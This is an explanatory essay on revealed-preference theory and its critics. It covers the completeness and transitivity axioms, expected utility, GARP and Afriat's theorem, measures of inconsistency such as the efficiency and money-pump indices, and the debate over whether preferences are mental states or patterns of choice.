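# Revealed preference and its critics: completeness, transitivity and commensurability in models of rational agents

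## Preferences, choices and utility functions

Economists use revealed-preference theory to infer what an agent prefers from what it chooses. Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938, and it belongs to a wider model of rational choice in which an agent ranks options and takes the highest-ranked one it can get. Such an agent behaves as if it were maximising a numerical quantity, which economists call utility. Economists use the model to explain what people buy, and since the 1950s many philosophers have treated a version of it as an account of how a rational agent ought to choose. Its critics doubt that agents have such rankings, or that rationality requires them. Most objections apply to only one of the model's assumptions, so the assumptions must first be stated exactly.

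### Preferences and choices

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) introduces preferences through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent ticks one of three answers: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. The answers don't record how strongly the agent prefers one option to the other.

Weak preference, written x ≽ y, means that x is at least as preferred as y. This single relation can describe every way an agent might compare two options. There are four possible cases: both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, only the first holds, only the second holds, or neither holds.

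| x ≽ y? | y ≽ x? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x (x ≻ y) |
| no | yes | strict preference for y (y ≻ x) |
| yes | yes | indifference (x ~ y) |
| no | no | preferential gap |

An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. One can distinguish a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly and checking whether the agent then prefers it, as an indifferent agent would. The standard theory excludes gaps by assuming completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It also assumes transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

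Preferences in this sense are attitudes, and people have them about things they will never choose, such as the weather. Economists describe behaviour with a choice function, which maps each non-empty set of options the agent might face to the option the agent would pick. For a job applicant, the function would give the job she would take from every possible shortlist, and the one she would take if every job in the world were open to her.

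Osborne and Rubinstein call a choice function rationalizable if, under some preference relation, the agent's choice from every set is the best option in it. This condition can rule out most choice functions. With three options, the agent can choose either option from each of the three pairs and any option from the full set, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Only six of these are rationalizable, one for each way of ranking the three options without ties.

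The restriction depends on ruling out ties, though. If the agent may pick any one of several equally good options, then all 24 functions fit someone who is indifferent between everything. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) makes the related point that an observer sees only the one option a person took, and the person may have been indifferent between that and several others. Choices can contradict the theory only if we add some further assumption.

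### What the ordinal theorem says

A utility function u gives each option a number. It represents an agent's preferences if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this basic result the ordinal representation theorem.

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. We can assign 1 to Amsterdam, her least preferred option, remove it, assign 2 to the worst remaining option, and continue until Cardiff gets 3. The general proof in Osborne and Rubinstein uses the same procedure, removing tied options together and giving them the same number. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is always a worst option to remove. Conversely, any ranking that numbers can represent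 must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" is transitive.

The numbers represent only the order of the traveller's preferences. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with −40, 0 and 7,000 would represent them equally well, as would any other numbers in the same order. The 7,000 assigned to Cardiff therefore does not measure how much she likes it.

If preferences need not be transitive, a traveller can prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but Amsterdam to Cardiff. A utility function representing these preferences would need u(Cardiff) > u(Bangkok) > u(Amsterdam) > u(Cardiff). This is impossible, because u(Cardiff) would have to be larger than itself.

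Dropping completeness does less obvious damage. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but has a preferential gap between Bangkok and each of the others. If a utility function assigns 2 to Cardiff and 1 to Amsterdam, it must also assign Bangkok a number, which will be either at least 2 or at most 2. The function therefore represents a weak preference between Bangkok and Cardiff that she does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a weaker representation is still possible, which requires only that u(x) be larger than u(y) whenever she strictly prefers x to y. Giving Bangkok 1.5 meets that condition, and so does giving it 0 or 10. However, nobody could tell her gaps from her preferences by reading the numbers.

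### Many values and one ranking

Completeness means that an agent can rank every pair of options. It is easy to confuse with commensurability, which means that a common scale can measure all the values at stake. An agent can care about several things that it refuses to trade against each other and still have complete preferences.

Even where a utility function exists, it need not measure any common currency of value, as a textbook example in Osborne and Rubinstein shows. A cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats. A filmgoer wants to sit as far back as possible, and she cares about being near the exit on the left only when comparing seats in the same row. No number of places to the left will make up for moving one row forward. Still, she can rank all 2,000 seats, and the function u = 50r − c + 1 represents her ranking, where r is the row, counted from the screen, and c is the column, counted from the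 left. The 50 in the formula comes from the number of seats in each row, not from a rate at which she would trade places for rows. If each row had 60 seats, the same formula would get her preferences wrong.

With infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function that represents it. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that this happens when both features vary continuously between 0 and 1 and the first again takes absolute priority. For each level of the first feature, the utility of having the most of the second feature would have to exceed the utility of having none, leaving an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different levels cannot overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility function can exist.

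An agent with several concerns, however, may not have a complete and transitive ranking, depending on how she combines them. A parent who ranks one holiday above another only when all her children agree will have transitive preferences, but she will not rank two holidays that her children disagree about. If she counts votes instead, and three children rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, she will prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two votes to one. The same cycle can arise when one person ranks options by three criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general result by Steedman and Krause from 1986 that no rule for combining rankings on separate aspects into an overall ranking meets four plausible-looking conditions and also always delivers completeness and transitivity.

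A gap in a person's preferences also does not prove that the values behind it are incommensurable. She may not have thought about the options yet, and may rank them once she does. Choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda is a harder case, because a person may find no common scale for the two losses however long she thinks.

### Lotteries and expected utility

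So far the traveller gets what she picks, but in most real decisions the outcome is uncertain. The model handles this by letting the options be lotteries, which yield various prizes with various probabilities. The obvious way to value a lottery is by its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Ordinal utilities can't support this calculation because they only rank the prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of prizes with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, but the second lottery now averages 5, more than the first.

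Frank Ramsey found in 1926 that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be used to fix the distances between the numbers, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944. If the traveller with the complete ranking is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where they are 1 and 5.

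This presupposes that she values gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that presupposition with four axioms about her preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers the first to the second or the second to the first.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers lottery p to q, and q to r, it weakly prefers p to r.
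- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers prize a to b and b to c, there is some probability, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between b for certain and a gamble that gives a with that probability and c otherwise.
- Independence: the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers a gamble between p and some third lottery r to the same gamble with q in place of p, so long as p and q have the same non-zero chance of coming up.

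With a finite set of prizes, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there are numbers v, one per prize, such that the agent always weakly prefers the lottery with the higher expected v. The proof in Osborne and Rubinstein uses the same approach as the Bangkok question. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each prize and some gamble between the best prize and the worst, and the chance of the best prize in that gamble becomes the prize's v. Independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how the agent ranks the lottery. The lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting the best prize rather than the worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected v, and the agent prefers the lottery that makes it larger. Choosing a zero and a unit fixes the numbers, as it does for a temperature scale.

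Completeness and transitivity alone do not make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. Consider a pessimist who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who judges every lottery by the worst prize it might yield. His ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, but he prefers Bangkok for certain to any gamble with even the slightest chance of Amsterdam, which violates continuity. He is also indifferent between Amsterdam for certain and a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, which violates independence.

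Ordinary people violate independence too. Osborne and Rubinstein report the answers of 7,932 students to two questions. The first offered $4,000 with probability 0.2 or $3,000 with probability 0.25. The second offered $4,000 with probability 0.8 or $3,000 for certain. The chances of winning in the first question are a quarter of those in the second, so independence requires choosing the same prize both times. But 44 per cent, a group in which Osborne and Rubinstein include themselves, chose the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second. This pattern is known as the Allais paradox. Only about half of the students gave answers consistent with expected utility.

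None of this refutes the theorem, which establishes only what follows if people satisfy the axioms, not that anybody does or should. Nor does it imply that the agent calculates anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can read the formula by taking utilities as basic and letting them dictate what to prefer, or by taking preferences as basic and deriving the utilities from them. The theorem directly supports the second reading. The first needs a separate argument that the numbers represent something in the agent's mind, and according to Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, whether they express how intensely someone desires an outcome is still in dispute. An obvious reason for doubt is that the numbers are derived from attitudes to gambles. A person who is averse to risky bets on money gets a utility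 function that flattens out as the sums grow, whether or not she gets less pleasure from each additional dollar.

Utility numbers cannot be compared between people, because two travellers with identical preferences over every lottery might care about the outcomes to very different degrees. The axioms also put no restriction on what an agent wants, so somebody who always picks the most painful option can satisfy all of them.

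### From pleasure to choice

Economists of the 1870s and 1880s, such as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth, used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and held that people bought whatever yielded the most of it. Edgeworth hoped for an instrument, a "hedonimeter", that would measure it, but none appeared. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) describes how introspection lost its standing as scientific observation, which left the theory of demand resting on something that nobody could properly observe. In 1915, Eugene Slutsky concluded that economics had to become completely independent of psychological assumptions.

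Vilfredo Pareto argued that if nobody can measure pleasure, economists should confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse. They could do this and still keep most of their theory, because any two utility functions that rank bundles of goods in the same order predict the same purchases. In 1934, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt consumer theory on that basis, starting from preferences and using utility as a convenient way to represent them.

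Preference was still something in the mind, however, and Samuelson complained in 1938 that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed that economists "start anew" and define preference by what people choose, with no reference to mental states. How radical he meant to be is disputed. He is usually described as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility for good, but Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews his early papers and finds that from around the middle of 1938 he was advocating an ordinal-utility approach.

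## How a set of choices becomes a utility function

Samuelson's proposal requires inferring people's preferences from their choices alone. The usual evidence is a record of what a shopper bought and at what prices, from which an economist can work out which other bundles of goods she could have afforded. The economist then assumes that she ranked none of those bundles above the one she bought.

### From receipts to comparisons

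Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea, and let (2, 4) mean two packets of coffee and four of tea. In the first week coffee costs $1 a packet and tea costs $2, and she buys (2, 4). In the second week coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and she buys (4, 2). She spends $10 each week, though she could have bought the other week's bundle for $8.

Let p·x denote the cost of bundle x at prices p, and let xₜ denote the bundle the shopper bought at prices pₜ. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) distinguish two comparisons in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. The bundle xₜ is revealed preferred to y if y would have cost no more (pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ), and strictly revealed preferred to y if y would have cost less. A shopper who takes one of two equally expensive bundles may be indifferent between them. But if y was cheaper, she could have bought y plus a little more of everything. If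 she prefers more to less, she must strictly prefer xₜ to y.

The assumption that she prefers more to less also rules out indifference between everything, which would fit any set of receipts. (A weaker assumption, local non-satiation, is enough: however close one looks around any bundle, there is another that she prefers to it.)

### Cycles and the three axioms

By this method, the coffee-and-tea shopper strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2) and also strictly prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4). No utility function can represent both preferences. Samuelson's weak axiom of 1938 rules out contradictions of this kind, but a contradiction can also involve more than two purchases. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, reproduce an example with three goods:

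| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of (4, 1, 1) | Cost of (1, 4, 1) | Cost of (1, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 5) | (4, 1, 1) | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| (5, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| (1, 5, 4) | (1, 1, 4) | 13 | 25 | 22 |

A shopper might buy bundle A when she can afford B, B when she can afford C, and C when she can afford A. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but the three together form a cycle. Economists find such cycles by linking the comparisons into chains and checking whether any chain returns to its starting bundle. The three standard axioms differ in which cycles they forbid.

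| Axiom | Author | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Paul Samuelson, 1938 | Buying x when a different bundle y is affordable, and buying y when x is affordable |
| Strong | Hendrik Houthakker, 1950 | A cycle of any length among different bundles, each bought when the next was affordable |
| Generalized (GARP) | Sydney Afriat, 1967; Hal Varian, 1982 | A cycle of any length in which at least one comparison is strict |

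The strong axiom applies to a shopper who has exactly one best bundle within every budget. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) allows ties, so a shopper can satisfy it while buying different bundles on two visits at identical prices. Afriat called his version "cyclical consistency", and Varian gave GARP its present name and form. With only two goods, a version of the weak axiom that allows ties is equivalent to GARP, so a two-good experiment cannot distinguish them.

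### Afriat's theorem

Any shopper who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because a cycle of revealed preferences that included a strict preference would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. Afriat (1964) proved the converse in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, showing that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some increasing utility function fits it.

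The construction begins with two numbers for each purchase t. One, uₜ, will be the utility of the bundle, and the other, λₜ, must be positive and plays the part of the utility of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy the Afriat inequality

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The last term is the extra cost of xₛ at prices pₜ, converted into utility. If xₛ would have cost $3 more than the bundle she bought, it can be better by at most three dollars' worth of utility. If it would have cost $2 less, it must be worse by at least two dollars' worth.

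For the coffee-and-tea shopper, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now swap her purchases, so that each week she buys more of whatever is cheap. She buys (4, 2) in the first week and (2, 4) in the second, for $8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost $10. She satisfies GARP, because she could never afford the bundle she didn't buy. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂, and we can satisfy them by setting both us to 0 and both λs to 1. The utility of any bundle x, including those she never bought, is then

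U(x) = the smallest value, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

For *a* packets of coffee and *b* of tea, this is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 8 and 2*a* + *b* − 8. The bundle she bought in the first week has a utility of 0. Every bundle she could have afforded that week has *a* + 2*b* ≤ 8, so its utility is at most 0, which makes her purchase optimal. The same argument works for the second week.

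Most of the general proof consists of finding the numbers u and λ. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the bundles into tiers, with the most preferred at the top, and work downwards. In each tier they set u low enough, and λ high enough, to satisfy the inequalities with the tiers above. They need GARP only for bundles in the same tier, where it guarantees that when the shopper bought one bundle, no other bundle in the tier was strictly cheaper.

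Afriat's function is also continuous and concave. Because it is concave, it assigns a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much utility as either bundle. Economists often assume both properties, and a finite set of purchases can contradict them only if it also violates GARP.

The utility function in the theorem is not unique. In the swapped example, we could have set u₂ to 1 or −1 instead of 0. These two values give opposite rankings of (2, 4) and (4, 2), and both fit the receipts. She has never chosen one of these bundles when she could afford the other, but any utility function will rank one above the other or assign them equal utility.

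### Choosing from a menu

A choice function covers every set of options that an agent might face, which is far more evidence than a pile of receipts. With that much evidence, simpler conditions will do. Amartya Sen stated two of them, which apply to agents who may find several options in a set acceptable:

- Alpha: if x is acceptable in a set, it is acceptable in every smaller set that contains it.
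- Beta: if x and y are both acceptable in a set, then in any larger set that includes it, either both are acceptable or neither is.

Suppose a job applicant would take a post in Leeds if every job were open to her. By alpha, she must also find it acceptable on any shortlist that includes it. If she finds Leeds and Bristol equally acceptable on a shortlist of two, then under beta, adding a third job can make both unacceptable but not just one.

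When an agent always picks a single option, beta holds trivially. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) notes that alpha, which it calls independence of irrelevant alternatives, is then equivalent to choosing by a preference relation. Menu-dependence, where a preference between two options changes with what else is on offer, violates alpha. When an agent may accept several options, choosing by a preference relation is equivalent to satisfying a version of the weak axiom, which amounts to alpha and beta together.

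The weak axiom is enough here because the agent faces every menu. If she picks a over b, b over c and c over a, she must still pick something from all three. Whichever option she picks, she rejected it in one of the pairs, which violates alpha. A shopper never faces a menu of exactly three bundles, so an economist who has only her purchase records must check for longer cycles directly.

Beta can fail when an agent has preferential gaps. Suppose the applicant has a gap between Leeds and Bristol, and still has one when Leeds offers a slightly higher salary. She will accept any job unless she prefers another on the list, so she will accept either of the original two. When the better-paid Leeds job is added, she will no longer accept the original Leeds job but will still accept Bristol, which satisfies alpha but violates beta.

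### Forced comparisons and borrowed transitivity

A shopper has to buy something, and revealed preference treats whatever she buys as preferred to the alternatives, whether or not she compared it with them.

The shopper originally bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2). For the same $10, she could have had (4, 3) in the first week and (3, 4) in the second. Perhaps her tastes changed between the two weeks, or she made a mistake. But she may also have had a preferential gap, wide enough that an extra packet didn't make her prefer either bundle, and simply picked one each time. All three explanations produce the same violation of GARP. With enough gaps, she could never contradict herself. If she prefers one bundle to another only when it has more of one good and no less of the other, any way of spending her whole budget is consistent with her preferences.

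Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, finds a related ambiguity in choices from menus. When the weak axiom fails, either the revealed preference relation is not complete and transitive, or it is but does not account for the choices. The failure alone doesn't show which. One way to learn more is to let people choose nothing, as in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024). This makes it possible to test transitivity without forcing a choice from people who may have no preference.

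If a shopper reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, we can infer that she prefers x to z only if her preferences are transitive. Aguiar and colleagues prove a counterpart of Afriat's theorem that doesn't need this inference. Purchases satisfy the tie-tolerant weak axiom if and only if they fit a suitable function r(x, y), which assigns a number to each pair of bundles rather than to each bundle. A positive number means that the shopper prefers x to y. Utility maximisation is the special case where r(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In other cases, her preferences may have gaps or form cycles, as they might if she decided by a majority vote among several conflicting motives.

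Researchers disagree about how often real violations depend on transitivity. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) compares households' efficiency scores under the weak axiom with their scores under GARP, and attributes only 7.7 per cent of violations, on average, to transitivity. Most of the inconsistency appeared in pairs of purchases. Aguiar and colleagues, however, cite a British expenditure survey in which choices generally violated GARP but satisfied the weak axiom. The two findings may be compatible. The household comparison misses any longer cycle that leaves a household's score unchanged, and the British result concerns a population whose preferences vary at random, not the same households over time.

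*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) interprets a failure of the weak axiom as a failure of completeness, since anyone who maximises a complete preference would satisfy the axiom. It interprets purchases that satisfy the weak axiom but violate GARP as a failure of transitivity. This classification depends on preferences staying fixed. A shopper whose tastes changed from one day to the next could violate the weak axiom even if she had a complete ranking on both days.

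### Measuring a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so someone who violates it by a few cents gets the same result as someone who violates it by choosing at random. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of degree, now known as the critical cost efficiency index. The calculation multiplies each budget by a fraction e and counts a bundle as affordable only if it would have cost no more than the reduced budget. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. For the coffee-and-tea shopper, the other bundle cost $8 out of a $10 budget, so the contradiction disappears once e falls to 0.8, which is her index.

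Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain the index in terms of overspending. If a shopper's index is 0.8, we can find a utility function under which she could not have saved materially more than 20 per cent of her spending on any purchase without losing utility. No well-behaved utility function does much better, because under each one she could have saved very nearly 20 per cent on at least one purchase.

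Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money-pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* to measure how much money a trader could extract from a consumer whose choices are inconsistent. In the first week, the trader sells her (2, 4) for $10 and buys (4, 2) on the market for $8. In the second week, he sells her (4, 2) for $10 and buys (2, 4) for $8. He ends up with the goods he started with and $4 of her money. She spent $20 in all, so the index is 4/20, or 0.2. She could have saved the same $4 by swapping the weeks in which she bought the two bundles, which would have brought her total to $16.

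A shopper can be open to this kind of trade without violating GARP. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes someone who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). She too would have saved money by swapping her purchases, but she may have wanted more in the second period because of a holiday. The trader would lose $2 in the first round before making $4 in the second. GARP fails only when a trader can profit overall without losing money in any round.

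In the coffee-and-tea example the two indices agree, since one minus the efficiency index equals the money-pump index (1 − 0.8 = 0.2). This happens because the shopper could have saved the same amount each week. In general the indices can differ greatly, because the efficiency index depends on the smallest budget reduction that breaks a cycle, while the money-pump index adds up the savings around the whole cycle. Echenique and colleagues construct a three-purchase cycle in which two of the comparisons hold with exact equality. The slightest reduction in the budgets breaks this cycle, so the efficiency index is 1 even though GARP fails. The money-pump index for the same purchases can be arbitrarily close to 1, so a trader could take nearly everything the shopper spends.

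The mean and median of the money-pump index over all violations are computationally hard to calculate, as Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper. With 26 purchases, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. The index can also jump when a purchase changes slightly, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes using such indices to evaluate and train language models.

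Empirical papers often interpret an efficiency index of 0.8 to mean that a consumer "wastes" 20 per cent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes a goal she could have achieved for less. The goal can't be her utility, because no utility function fits her choices. If the goal is to get the same bundles, the index doesn't measure what she could have saved. In his example, a consumer buys two different bundles on two occasions, spending $1 each time. The second bundle would have cost 50 cents on the first occasion, and the first would have cost 80 cents on the second. Her index is 0.8, but by swapping the purchases she would have spent $1.30 instead of $2, a saving of 35 per cent.

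Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's more careful wording, so little dispute remains about what a single score means. His objection to using the scores to compare people is harder to answer. He imagines Alice and Bob, who have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Alice is clearly more consistent, but both score 0.8. In another example, the person whose two sets of tastes are further apart gets the higher score. There is also no natural pass mark. Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons".

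### Tests that are easy to pass

A high score may also reflect the budgets more than the shopper. Suppose the coffee-and-tea shopper had chosen at random, with every point on each week's $10 budget line equally likely. She would violate GARP only if, in both weeks, she landed on the third of the line where her bundle would have cost less than $10 at the other week's prices. The chance of that is one in nine, so she would pass the test eight times out of nine. If she had more than $20 to spend in the second week, she could not fail, because her first budget would lie entirely inside her second.

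Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 measuring a test's power by simulating consumers who choose at random and counting how many fail. Power tends to be low when incomes vary a lot and relative prices vary little, as they do in many household surveys. Even this check can miss differences between tests. Echenique gives two sets of budgets that look equally demanding by this measure, but someone with two conflicting sets of tastes scores about 0.2 on one and shows no violation on the other.

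Supermarket prices change often enough for a more demanding test. Echenique and colleagues followed the food purchases of 494 American households for two years and found that 396 of them violated GARP. Most of the violations were small. The money-pump index was typically about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 a month for the average household, and the researchers could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices caused the violations.

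Dembo and colleagues analysed a more demanding laboratory test, in which 154 people each divided money among three assets 50 times, at widely varying prices. Each asset paid out in one of three possible states, and the participants knew the probability of only one state. Only 20 participants satisfied GARP exactly. None fitted expected utility exactly if they treated the three states as equally likely, and allowing other probabilities made little difference. One participant almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds to avoid the uncertainty. That person's efficiency index was 0.943 for maximising some utility function, but only 0.660 for maximising expected utility.

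## Whether a preference is more than a pattern of choices

The laboratory participant who hedged between two assets presumably disliked uncertainty. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether attributing this dislike to the participant adds anything to the list of 50 purchases. Behaviourists hold that a preference for x over y is only a pattern in which the person chooses x, or would choose it, when y is available. Mentalists hold that the preference is a state of mind that, together with the person's beliefs, causes the choice.

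### Economics without minds

In *The case for mindless economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviourism against neuroeconomics. Neuroeconomists wanted to test economic models against physiological and psychological evidence, and to measure welfare by what makes people happy rather than by what they choose. Gul and Pesendorfer replied that economists have data about choices and build models to explain those choices. They point out that a person's degree of risk aversion "cannot be identified through a physiological examination", only through what she chooses (quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015). On their view, two theories that predict the same choices in every situation have the same content, even if one mentions fear and the other greed.

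Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, recommends leaving out the mental causes of choice because they are so varied, a reason a behaviourist can accept without being suspicious of minds. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and researchers have fitted the same models to rats, pigeons and other primates. Treating preferences as patterns in choices lets one theory cover every agent that responds consistently to its circumstances, including those that a theory of considered judgements would exclude because they make none.

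Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, answer Gul and Pesendorfer by separating the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could use only evidence about choices and still hold a theory about the mental states behind them. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, since whatever a choice reveals is presumably something other than the choice. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices. Other sciences have gained new kinds of evidence over time, and economists could ask people why they chose as they did.

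Dietrich and List base their positive argument on ordinary scientific practice. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them. The best economic theories require preferences, so economists should provisionally believe in preferences too. Dietrich and List use "mental state" in a modest sense. If something plays the role of motivating an agent's actions, that is good evidence that it is a preference, whatever brain processes underlie it. They therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that neuroscience will not replace economics.

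The comparison with electrons overstates how well supported economics is. Dietrich and List exempt from their argument theories that we have independent reason to doubt, and laboratory violations of GARP or independence give us such a reason. Dietrich and List also allow that a model can simplify a mental state, as a physicist's model simplifies a planet. With that allowance, their argument supports the view that something in people's minds motivates their choices, but it doesn't show that this is a complete and transitive ranking.

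### What the chooser believes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. His example is Romeo, who drinks poison beside the sleeping Juliet when he could have waited for her to wake. An observer who knew only those two options and his choice would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. In fact he preferred a life with her but believed that she was dead. The observer cannot start by inferring Romeo's beliefs, because his drinking the poison is evidence that he thinks Juliet is dead only if we already know that he wants to live with her. Economists who study shoppers rarely meet this difficulty, because they assume that shoppers know what they are buying.

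Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists must know something about an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the agent's options. Romeo thinks he is choosing between death and life without Juliet. Once we describe his options that way, his choice correctly reveals that he prefers death to life without her. Thoma asks that the description be consistent with what the agent believes about the options and include any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice. A preference is then still a choice between options, described as the agent sees them.

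Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, finds this insufficient. Suppose someone knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mistakes each for the other and takes the petrol. The descriptions "a cup of water" and "a cup of petrol" seem consistent with her beliefs about what is on offer, yet she doesn't prefer petrol. Describing each cup as she sees it would fix that case. Someone who merely suspects that an apple is made of wax is a harder case. Whether she takes the apple depends on how strongly she suspects this and how much she would mind, so a list of things she believes is not enough.

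Leonard Savage's 1954 theory can represent an agent's uncertainty about whether a piece of fruit is real. It treats an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, for example an apple if the fruit is real and a lump of wax if it isn't. Savage derived an agent's probabilities from her preferences among such acts, which should suit a behaviourist. But someone who watches her reach for the fruit must first work out which rule she is choosing. Schwarz argues that this requires a description of the act that fits every state, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". The observer can't get that description from the movement of her hand.

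The philosopher Lukas Beck, writing in 2024 against several recent defences of behaviourism, objects to Thoma's requirement that a description of someone's options include whatever would change their choice. Thoma drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting, so a description of her options must mention the meeting. Beck asks why it must include the meeting when it can leave out so many of her other beliefs about the morning. The obvious answer is that her preferences are sensitive to meetings. The features that would change her choice are exactly those she cares about, so Beck concludes that Thoma's account still relies on people's motives under another name.

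A behaviourist could reply that she learned that meetings affect what Thoma drinks by watching Thoma's choices, without a theory of motives. That works for circumstances she has already observed. But to predict what Thoma will drink before a funeral, she must decide whether a funeral is relevantly like a meeting, and she can't tell that from the record of past mornings. Knowing that Thoma wanted to stay calm would help her decide.

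### Total evaluations

Hausman holds that preferences, as economists use the term, are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one option against another, and subjective because they rank options as the agent understands them. They are total because they include everything that influences the choice apart from beliefs and constraints, even the moral commitments that Sen treats as a separate motive. A total evaluation can still rest on a whim.

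Thoma objects that the options in decision theory are too specific for people to evaluate. A flatmate can explain a woman's choice of morning drinks by saying that she likes the taste of coffee and wanted to calm her nerves before the meeting. These are attitudes to coffee and to calm in general. A consistent preference relation needs options like "coffee on a morning with no meeting, when there is plenty of milk and nobody to impress". Thoma doubts that people form attitudes to anything so detailed. They may weigh a few general wants, but often this leads only to a choice of drink. A mentalist who reads the model literally would have to credit the woman with many attitudes for which there is no evidence, while a behaviourist only has to record what she drinks.

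Hausman answers that the agent's choices are no more detailed than her attitudes. Her choices show only that she drinks coffee one day and tea the next, and an observer who has learned about the meetings will still be surprised when she has tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat. Mentalists and behaviourists both idealise when they assume that preferences stay the same across contexts, and both can describe the options in more detail until the assumption is accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

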